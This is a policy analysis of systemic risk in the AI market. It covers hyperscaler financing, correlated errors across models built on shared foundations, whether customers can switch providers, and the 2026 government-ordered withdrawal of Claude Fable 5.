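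By November the Bank's figures had grown. It expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds during 2026, about 8% of the total from investment-grade companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of the total is therefore money the companies have promised but not yet borrowed. SpaceX added a $32 billion debt deal to pay for access to chips, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), which quoted the Bank's warning of a "deepening of interconnections across the global financial system".

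A fall in share prices had by then partly tested whether losses would spread. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value, though they regained some of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a Chinese-language account of the November report. Some hedge funds, which invest partly with borrowed money, made the swings bigger by cutting their borrowing. The Bank found little of the trouble had spread to other markets, but thought that in a worse fall the same investors might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

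## Whether systems built on the same models make the same mistakes

Businesses that use the same model can make the same mistake even when the model is online and the businesses owe each other nothing. Suppose three banks use the same model to read the payslips that people send with loan applications, and it misreads the format that one foreign payroll company uses. The model understates the income of an applicant with such a payslip, so all three banks turn them down.

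Customers notice an outage and can turn to a fallback. When a model gives a wrong answer that looks right, they have no reason to switch, so the mistake can last until somebody compares decisions across banks, which competitors seldom do. Less advanced models can also make such mistakes, so many of these failures fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In farming, a monoculture means that one disease can destroy a region's harvest because every field has the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that are similar but not identical, because they share training data or a foundation model. The wider sense fits the AI market better,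 since companies build many different products on the same few models.

### How often two systems fail together

Suppose two systems each get a share p of cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on p × p of the cases. Their errors are correlated if they fail on the same cases more often than that. A correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how much more often: it is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 if the two systems always fail together. The chance that both fail on a given case is

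**both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

To see why, we can score a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The chance that both systems are wrong is then the product of their average scores, p², plus the covariance of the scores. Each system's variance is p(1 − p), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p). The table gives the results for two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both systems fail | Compared with independent errors |
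|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 × |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 3.25 × |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 × |
| 1 | 10% | 10 × |

The systems in every row have the same accuracy, so a customer who tested them one at a time would see no difference. The difference appears when a business uses one system to check the other. If their errors are independent, the second system repeats one in ten of the first system's mistakes. At ρ = 0.5, it repeats more than half.

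The last column shows outcome homogenization, a measure that Bommasani and colleagues introduced. It is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. The measure works for any number of decision-makers, including human ones. Bommasani and colleagues wanted it to separate similarity from accuracy, because very accurate systems can still all fail the same few people.

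However, the ratio can be misleading by itself. If each system were wrong only 1% of the time and ρ were still 0.5, the ratio would rise to 50.5, even though the share of people failed by both systems would drop from 5.5% to about 0.5%. A regulator would also need to look at the number of people affected.

### How a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

The usual worry about monoculture is a sudden shock, such as a recession that makes every lender's credit model wrong at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

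In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators, who make mistakes independently of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Two candidates are equally good and one is weak. The algorithm is better than either firm's evaluators at spotting the weak one:

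| Where the ranking puts the weak candidate | A firm's own evaluators | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 4% |
| Middle | 30% | 29% |
| Bottom | 60% | 67% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. The weak candidate gets a job unless the algorithm ranks them last, so the chance of a bad hire is 33%.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the first to hire takes the weak candidate 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second firm hires the weak candidate if its evaluators rank them first (10%), or if its evaluators rank them second and the first firm has already hired the evaluators' top choice (half of 30%). That adds 25% of 90%, or 22.5%, so the total chance that one of the firms hires the weak candidate is 32.5%. This is slightly lower than with the better algorithm, because the second firm uses a separate ranking instead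 of taking the runner-up on a list that may be wrong.

A firm that went back to its own evaluators while its rival kept the algorithm would make a bad hire 17% of the time on average, compared with 16.5% if it kept the algorithm too. Both firms therefore keep the algorithm, although both would do better if neither used it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both choose but that lowers the total quality of the people they hire. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list. The second is that a firm does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result with Braess's paradox, in which a new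 road makes everyone's journey slower.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluators. Either way, the firm is worse off than when both firms relied on people, because its rival now takes better candidates. When both use the algorithm, the rival is worse off too. Making the algorithm slightly more accurate gives both firms a reason to adopt it but doesn't make up the whole loss.

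The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, total quality was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's payoff was 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another it can be better to use the same ranking as a competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

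This result is therefore weak support for imposing duties on AI providers. It is more useful as a warning that customers' choice of a shared model is poor evidence that the model is good for everyone, because a choice can be right for each customer and still leave the group worse off.

### Whether shared components lead to shared failures

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. They used German credit records and American census data to train models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from different records drawn from the same source.

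Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people, although the average error rates in the two versions were almost identical. There were exceptions, and the pattern was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that only compared groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on the photographs shared more failures than models built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP had learned from a much larger one.

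The method of adapting the foundation model also affected how much failures overlapped. In tests on text, they overlapped most when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. But a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that retrained all of them. The proportion of parameters that two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.

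These models were small by today's standards and were tested on simple classification. Many businesses now use a provider's model unchanged and only add instructions and documents. This is closest to leaving the base model untouched, so their systems' failures may overlap more than these mixed results suggest, but the experiments did not test that possibility.

### How similar different providers' models are

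A market with several providers would offer some protection if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

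| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who used one to check the other on these questions would have gained almost nothing.

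They then used a regression to find out what predicted agreement. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to it.

| Factor | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both models come from the same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Both have the same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 | +5.0 |

Models with common origins tended to make more similar mistakes on both leaderboards. On HELM, which includes many of the best-known commercial models, high accuracy was linked to similar mistakes much more strongly than having the same developer was. The models businesses most want to use may therefore make the most similar mistakes, even when the models come from competing companies.

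Some of this agreement may have less worrying explanations. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose the same one, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models would also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong.

Similar mistakes are a problem when one model grades another, which is a common and inexpensive way to check quality. In one study, each grading model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It inflated scores most for models from its own company or family. A bank that paid a second provider to check the first would face the same problem to some degree.

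#### Forecasts of real events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability that the answer was yes for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, so each model's error could be calculated as its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

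Some of the answers had probably appeared in the models' training data. Removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely left the average error correlation at 0.78. At that level, the average of three models' forecasts is equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasts by the standard formula, or 1.3 by Spiro's calculation.

The 0.77 correlation greatly exaggerates how much the models share, however, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If half the questions turned out yes and two forecasters chose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcomes alone would give their errors a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human crowds, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but gives no figure for individual people answering these same questions, which would have been the fair comparison.

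Spiro also looked for signs that people were copying the models' mistakes. Among 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a small one. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than these models were, which makes them unlikely to defer to a chatbot.

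The models in both studies are old by late 2026. If errors become more alike as accuracy improves, newer models could share an even larger proportion of their mistakes, though they make fewer mistakes overall.

### How much agreement to expect

All of these findings come from comparing the agreement between models with an expected level. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that researchers' conclusions depend heavily on how they choose that level. The criticism comes partly from within the field, since Garg also worked on the leaderboard study and Raghavan on the hiring model.

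Two models with nothing in common can still make many of the same mistakes, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, on which each model is wrong 5% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which each is wrong 55% of the time. Each model is wrong on 30% of the questions overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9%. Instead, both will be wrong on about 15%, nearly all of them hard questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would calculate a correlation of about 0.3 between the models' errors.

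Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to account for differences in model ability and question difficulty. The method estimates both and uses them to predict how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. Agreement beyond these predictions is possible evidence of monoculture. When they applied the method to the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

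That doesn't prove that the HELM models are independent, because the method learns from the models themselves which questions are hard. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look difficult, so monoculture is hardest to detect in the markets where there is most of it. In a test on models that predict people's incomes, the method found almost no excess agreement among 40 models of one closely related type when they were analysed alone, but excess agreement appeared after models of other types were added. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on HELM.

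They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that researchers should choose baselines for theoretical reasons and check whether their results hold under several. For HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar to test. For Hugging Face, they found that models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects the models were good at, and they took this as evidence of some monoculture.

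The choice of baseline matters less for some purposes than for others. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 15% of the test. A hospital that relies on two models to catch each other's mistakes needs to know that number, whatever the reason for the mistakes. The reason matters to a regulator deciding whether to blame a provider or whether more providers would help. If a task is hard for every model, neither designating a company nor adding competitors will make the mistakes less common.

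### The defence of shared algorithms

People also disagree about whether it matters that firms make the same mistakes. Critics worry most that a shared algorithm will shut the same person out of every opportunity. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared algorithms against this and other objections, mainly using hiring as its example.

If the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people will be left without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same ranking, because the people ranked above them have already taken jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. With a shared ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings, or a third. With separate rankings, they miss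 out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also a third.

The résumé experiment by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. They had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated what would happen if firms used the ratings in different ways.

One study assumed that each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75% would get none.

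The results were different in a simulation of actual hiring, with 30 jobs for 60 applicants. Applicants who got jobs were closer to their first choice when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Sending out 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. People with time to apply everywhere therefore had less of an advantage when firms shared a model.

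Among the language-model arrangements, the firms did worst with a single model picked at random, which was the least likely to match the strongest applicants with jobs. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more. The experiment measured applicants' strength by human ratings of a few hundred pairs of résumés and jobs, so it is better evidence of which arrangements do better than of how much better they do.

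Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the information firms lose by sharing a ranking, because several independent opinions usually contain more information than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate rankings led to better hires than a single shared ranking of the same quality, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate opinions did best. They admit that this may be impractical, since someone would first have to collect every firm's information. If one supplier managed it, every customer would also depend on that supplier staying online.

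They also argue that critics exaggerate the advantage of separate decisions by assuming that the errors would be independent. Human recruiters share prejudices, such as favouring attractive candidates, and different algorithms learn from overlapping data. Competition should also limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

Their defence is strongest where the number of places is fixed, as in jobs or college admissions, because one person's wrongful rejection is then another person's opportunity. They extend it to lending on the grounds that lenders have a certain amount of money to lend, but this is less convincing because lenders can also hold the money back.

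Many uses of foundation models have no quota. If every hospital's model misses the same dangerous drug interaction, no other patient is better off. The same is true when every company's coding assistant leaves software open to the same attack, or when every bank's fraud filter blocks the same honest payments. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. A regulator concerned with AI providers would therefore have to treat hiring as a special case, although researchers have studied it most.

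### Whether better training can separate the mistakes

If similar training causes similar mistakes, providers might be able to train models whose mistakes overlap less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which a developer has one dataset and wants to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

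If a model trained on a random sample has a 5% chance of getting a particular person's case wrong, three models trained on independent samples have a 0.0125% chance of all getting it wrong. It is harder to work out how close to that figure three models can come when they share a single dataset.

Whether systems built on the same models make the same mistakes depends on the source of the mistake. Some mistakes arise because the training data leave something out. Suppose one in 1,000 qualified borrowers has an unusual work history, and the models learn from 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records describes such a borrower, in which case every model trained on them may reject such people. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any training method needs the amount of data to be multiplied by a factor that grows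 with log(1/γ) to push the chance of a joint failure below a target γ.

In other cases, the mistake comes from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. Training again on the same data with new random numbers can then help. Their guarantee requires a training method that is stable in a particular sense: with the random numbers fixed, two different samples of data must lead to the same prediction about a given person, except with a small probability η. If a single model has a chance q below one half of getting that person wrong, then with probability at least 1 − √η over the choice of data, the chance that k retrained models all fail is at most

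**(2q + √η)ᵏ**

For q = 5%, η = 1% and three models, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of possible datasets. That is much lower than 5% but much higher than the 0.0125% for independent data. Stability also requires a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/η². Cohen and colleagues say it is more efficient to give each model its own part of a larger dataset, unless a developer needs a stable method for other reasons.

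Their appendix covers the case closest to foundation models, in which several firms adapt the same pretrained model. Suppose training a base model has a 10% chance of leaving a blind spot that makes every system built on it fail on a certain kind of case, and that without the blind spot none of them fail. Three firms that build on the same base then have a 10% chance of all failing, compared with 0.1% if each builds on a separately trained base. Repeating only the adaptation stage can't generally repair a blind spot in the base.

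The proofs cover only yes-or-no decisions, and the lower bound assumes that a perfect rule exists. They don't establish how common such blind spots are in commercial models. They also assume that separately trained base models are independent, which the leaderboard results cast doubt on. They do show that a business cannot count on getting a second opinion by fine-tuning the same model again.

### What a count of links would miss

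Counting contracts does not reveal correlated errors, just as it does not reveal that banks hold the same bad assets. For example, two markets might each have 100 hospitals that use AI to read scans. All the hospitals in the first market use one provider, while five providers serve 20 hospitals each in the second, but those providers' models make almost the same mistakes.

Basel's market-share scoring gives the single provider 10,000 points and each of the five providers 2,000. This makes sense for outages, because a failure at one of the five would affect a fifth as many hospitals. But the two markets are nearly the same for mistakes. If each model misreads 10% of scans and the correlation between providers' errors is 0.9, a patient who gets a second opinion at a hospital with a different provider will get two wrong readings 9.1% of the time, compared with at most 10% at a hospital with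 the same provider.

Counting links can also exaggerate the danger. Two businesses that heavily adapt the same model may share fewer failures than two that train small models on the same data, as happened with the celebrity photographs. An indicator that counts the products using a shared model would therefore measure the opportunity for common mistakes, not how often they happen.

Measuring how often two providers' models fail on the same case requires giving both models the same test. A provider can't work this out from its own records, whereas a bank can report how much it owes from its own books. Testing is fairly easy for general questions, because leaderboards already collect the answers, as Kim and colleagues point out. It is harder for the tasks that matter most to a regulator, such as reading scans or screening payments, where the right answers may be confidential or take months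 to emerge.

Even a good measure of similarity would not show which company to designate. If five providers' models share a blind spot because they learned from the same public data, each provider contributes to the risk and none could remove it alone. Extra duties on the largest provider would leave the other four with the same blind spot. Designation makes more sense when the mistakes come from one provider's model and spread to the systems built on it.

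If two models are similar, one is a poor check on the other's mistakes but can be a good replacement for it. A business whose instructions and tests work equally well with both can switch between them quickly in an outage. A market could therefore score well on substitutability partly because its models are similar enough to make the same mistakes.

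## Whether users can switch to another provider in time

When a provider fails, a similar model elsewhere on the market is only part of what its customers need. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Capability: another model does the customer's task well enough.
2. Capacity: the company that runs the other model has enough spare computing power for the extra work.
3. Time: the customer can move before the interruption does serious harm.

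A hospital can't switch to an excellent alternative if that provider is turning new customers away. A bank that has to screen its payments tonight can't use a rival's idle servers if it needs two weeks to test a new model. Whether users can switch in time also depends on the task, so the same provider may be easy for one customer to replace and impossible for another.

The Basel indicators use market share as a proxy for substitutability. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board suggested more direct indicators for AI services: their relative cost and performance, the cost and time of switching, the number of competing providers, and the number of firms that rely on one company for several layers of their AI system, such as the model and the cloud. None of these measures spare capacity. The board also found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth.

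### Whether another model is good enough

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later on the orders of the US government. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best public model, or switch to a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The gap between the models depended on the task. Owen, in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8 vs GPT-5.5*, compared scores on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects. Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 about 69% and GPT-5.5 58.6%. A team that used Fable 5 for such work could therefore expect failures to rise from about 20 tasks in 100 to 31 with Opus 4.8, or 41 with GPT-5.5. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, at 82.7% against 80.5%.

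Small differences in accuracy add up when an AI agent works through many steps on its own. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time. Agents can often notice and correct their own mistakes, which narrows the gap, but a drop in quality will probably affect a company that uses agents for long jobs more than one that uses a chatbot to draft letters.

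The best model may not keep its lead for long. On 12 July, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol as "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model", about a month after Fable 5 came out. A customer who loses access to a provider can use only the models available at that time, but a regulator setting duties that will last for years should consider how quickly rivals catch up.

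Many customers don't need the best model. Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion* reports that six models handled 80% of the volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, in the week of 10 August. The most-used models had 77% of the quality of the best available and cost $0.50 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $20 for Fable 5. People who choose a service built for comparing models probably care more about price than a typical bank does, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

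### Open-weight models as a fallback

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can download and run it. A company that has its own copy keeps the model even if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders it to stop offering the model. If a company instead rents the model from a hosting firm that fails, the company can find another host with exactly the same model and won't have to adapt its instructions or repeat most of its tests.

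Open-weight models also became much more popular during 2026. Vercel's gateway, like OpenRouter, connects applications to many models. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026), open-weight models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens, up from 11% in April. The Chinese company DeepSeek alone had 22.6%, less than two percentage points behind Google. Open-weight models took less than 4% of spending, so their tokens cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as those of closed models.

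Customers still paid more for the work that mattered most to them. Anthropic received at least 72% of spending in every use that Vercel classes as high-stakes. Higher prices explain part of this, since Anthropic received 61% of all spending but processed 32% of tokens. But many customers who could have switched to a much cheaper model for important work chose not to.

That choice doesn't show what they would accept in an emergency. A law firm that prefers the best model may still find a weaker one far better than none.

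An open-weight model protects a customer better against a provider's withdrawal than against a shortage of computing power. A bank can store the files of a large model cheaply, but running it for thousands of staff takes expensive machines that most banks would have to rent. Small models need much less computing power, as the FSB noted, so a small model on the bank's own computers could keep basic work going.

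### Whether rivals have room

If a provider with 40% of the market's traffic fails while rivals serving the other 60% are running at 80% of their capacity, the rivals can handle 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 points of traffic in total, so they have room for 15 more. That is 37.5% of the displaced traffic, and the other 25 points would go unserved.

If the failed provider had a share *s* of the traffic and its rivals are using a fraction *u* of their capacity, the share of the displaced load that they can absorb is

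**(1 − s)(1 − u) ÷ (s × u)**

up to a maximum of 100%. The table shows how quickly it falls.

| Failed provider's share of traffic | Rivals at 60% of capacity | Rivals at 80% of capacity | Rivals at 90% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 40% | 100% | 37.5% | 17% |
| 60% | 44% | 17% | 7% |

Rivals can take on all of a failed provider's customers only if their idle capacity is at least as large as the traffic that provider carried. A larger provider displaces more traffic when it fails and leaves less capacity elsewhere to absorb it. If rivals are running at 80% of capacity, doubling the failed provider's market share from 20% to 40% raises the traffic they can't absorb from zero to a quarter of the whole market's traffic.

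This supports the Basel Committee's use of market share as a proxy. It also suggests that a score proportional to market share would understate the difference between a large AI provider and a medium-sized one.

The example leaves out ways to stretch capacity. Rivals could slow their answers, limit free users, run smaller models or delay less urgent work until night. If urgent work made up less than 15 of the 40 displaced points, they would have room for all of it. In a 2024 survey that the FSB cites, UK financial firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had set up for them as highly material. That figure counts uses rather than traffic, and rivals would have no particular reason to serve urgent users first. They would more likely prioritize their existing customers and whoever paid most.

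Rivals could expand over a longer period. To replace a provider with 40% of the market, they would need to serve two-thirds more traffic. Traffic through Vercel's gateway grew 29% in one month, and at that rate would grow by two-thirds in two months. But a single gateway can grow quickly by using existing capacity, while the whole industry may have to build or rent data centres.

Whether users can switch in time also depends on why the provider failed. If a data centre loses power, its capacity disappears. If a provider goes bankrupt, its data centres are still there, and rivals could rent them after agreeing terms with the owners. A government order against one model may remove no capacity at all.

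There is little direct evidence on how much spare computing capacity rival providers have. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from some of its subscription plans because it was unsure it had enough computing power. Willison noted that the company kept postponing the date and linked the delays to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. It remains unproven whether displaced Claude and Grok users overloaded ChatGPT in the September outage.

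### How long it takes to move

A chatbot user can switch to another website in a minute, but a company that has built a model into its software first has to find every place that uses it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings in both test and live systems. Some companies set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, so they could depend on a model that nobody there deliberately chose.

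Changing the model's name in the software may take only minutes, but the new model can behave differently. Developers tailor their instructions to a particular model, and a replacement may format its answers in a way that the rest of the software can't read. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised companies to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or a different way of using tools. It also warned them not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its other models.

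Testing a new model can take longer than the technical work of switching to it. Suppose an insurer's claims tool makes a mistake in 2% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error rate of 4% in a replacement, at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer has to check about 480 of the replacement's decisions. At ten minutes each, that takes 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person.

An insurer that has already prepared and tested a fallback model can switch almost at once, but it has to repeat the tests whenever its main model or the fallback changes. A company that has never had a long outage may be tempted to skip this continuing work.

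In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, recommended that companies keep contracts with several AI providers and place a layer of software between applications and models, so that they can change either without rebuilding the other. Forrester's Charlie Dai gave ITPro similar advice after the September outage and added that companies need fallback procedures for their staff. Gateways such as Vercel's already provide this layer, although the customer then depends on the gateway too.

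Buyers may instead be concentrating on fewer providers. Tunguz, an investor, expects large companies to concentrate their contracts on one or two AI vendors, as they did with cloud computing. According to the FSB, the three most-named model providers in the British survey made up 44% of all the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Two vendors can be enough if the customer has tested both for the same task, but neither is a ready substitute if the customer uses one for coding and the other for customer service.

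#### Lock-in from bundled services

Large technology companies often sell models together with cloud storage, computing power and business software. The FSB warned that some bundles come with prices or conditions that discourage customers from using other companies' products, and that some models run best on their developer's own infrastructure. Agents could also make switching harder because companies connect them to many internal tools. An insurer that replaces an agent has to connect the new one to its email, claims database and payment system, and set the new agent's permissions.

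Bundling can also make it easier to change models. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer models from several developers, so a customer may be able to replace one with another under the same contract and security rules. The same arrangement makes the cloud company harder to leave. A regulator who looked only at how easily customers can change models would miss their dependence on the cloud company.

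### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 withdrawal is a natural experiment in forced switching, because its timing was unrelated to the customers or to a technical fault. Anthropic also withdrew Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't immediately separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. NDTV reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

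By 9:59 that evening, software that called either model received an error message suggesting Opus 4.8 instead, according to *Grounded*, a newsletter article on the shutdown. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, dropped Fable 5 the same day, according to a timeline in OutlierKit's *Claude Fable 5 discontinued*. Tech Jack Solutions, an IT website, reported that customers who used the models through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also lost access. Buying the same model through a second company therefore did not protect customers.

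The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained why it had imposed the controls.

#### What customers lost

Within four days, the new model Fable 5 was receiving 22% as many requests as Opus 4.8 on Vercel's gateway. If all of those requests had moved to Opus 4.8 after the order, its traffic there would have risen by 22%. Anthropic could probably have handled this increase easily, since it no longer needed computers to run Fable 5. This was about as easy as a forced switch can be, because customers could also keep the same provider, contract and API.

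The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that Indian companies had suffered "an operational shock", but none of the executives in the article quantified their losses. Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because the model had been available for only three days. It added that people might have to take back work that depended on the most advanced capability.

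Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in June, largely because of the restriction, but has since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article from August.

The episode tested capability and switching time a little, but hardly tested capacity. Customers had managed without Fable 5 until 9 June, and Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed online. An order covering every Claude model would have sent far more work to other companies, and customers would have had to adapt years-old systems instead of ones they had changed that week.

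#### Rivals under the same government

OpenAI could not fully replace the missing models either. It previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners. A report that the administration had approved a broad launch came on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore could not use GPT-5.6, which Willison later placed in the same class as Fable 5, at any time during the withdrawal.

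A government can disrupt every provider under its authority at once. A European bank that uses one American provider could switch to a second American provider after a technical fault, but a US export order could cut off both. An open-weight model would protect the bank better against such an order, if the model could do the work.

The risk is also hard for customers to estimate. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, regards the framework as effectively a licensing system. Customers can use a provider's past outages to plan for technical faults, but they have no comparable record for estimating how often governments will intervene.

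Access to a substitute also varied by organisation. About 200 organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with an earlier model called Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some of them, including the industrial security company Dragos, could still use the model. Anthropic had also invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join, but then told it that access was no longer possible. A regulator could therefore not have counted Mythos Preview as a substitute for every organisation.

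### Government agencies that had to leave Anthropic

The US government had already forced some customers off Anthropic's models that year. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary said the defence department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that defence and intelligence agencies had reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

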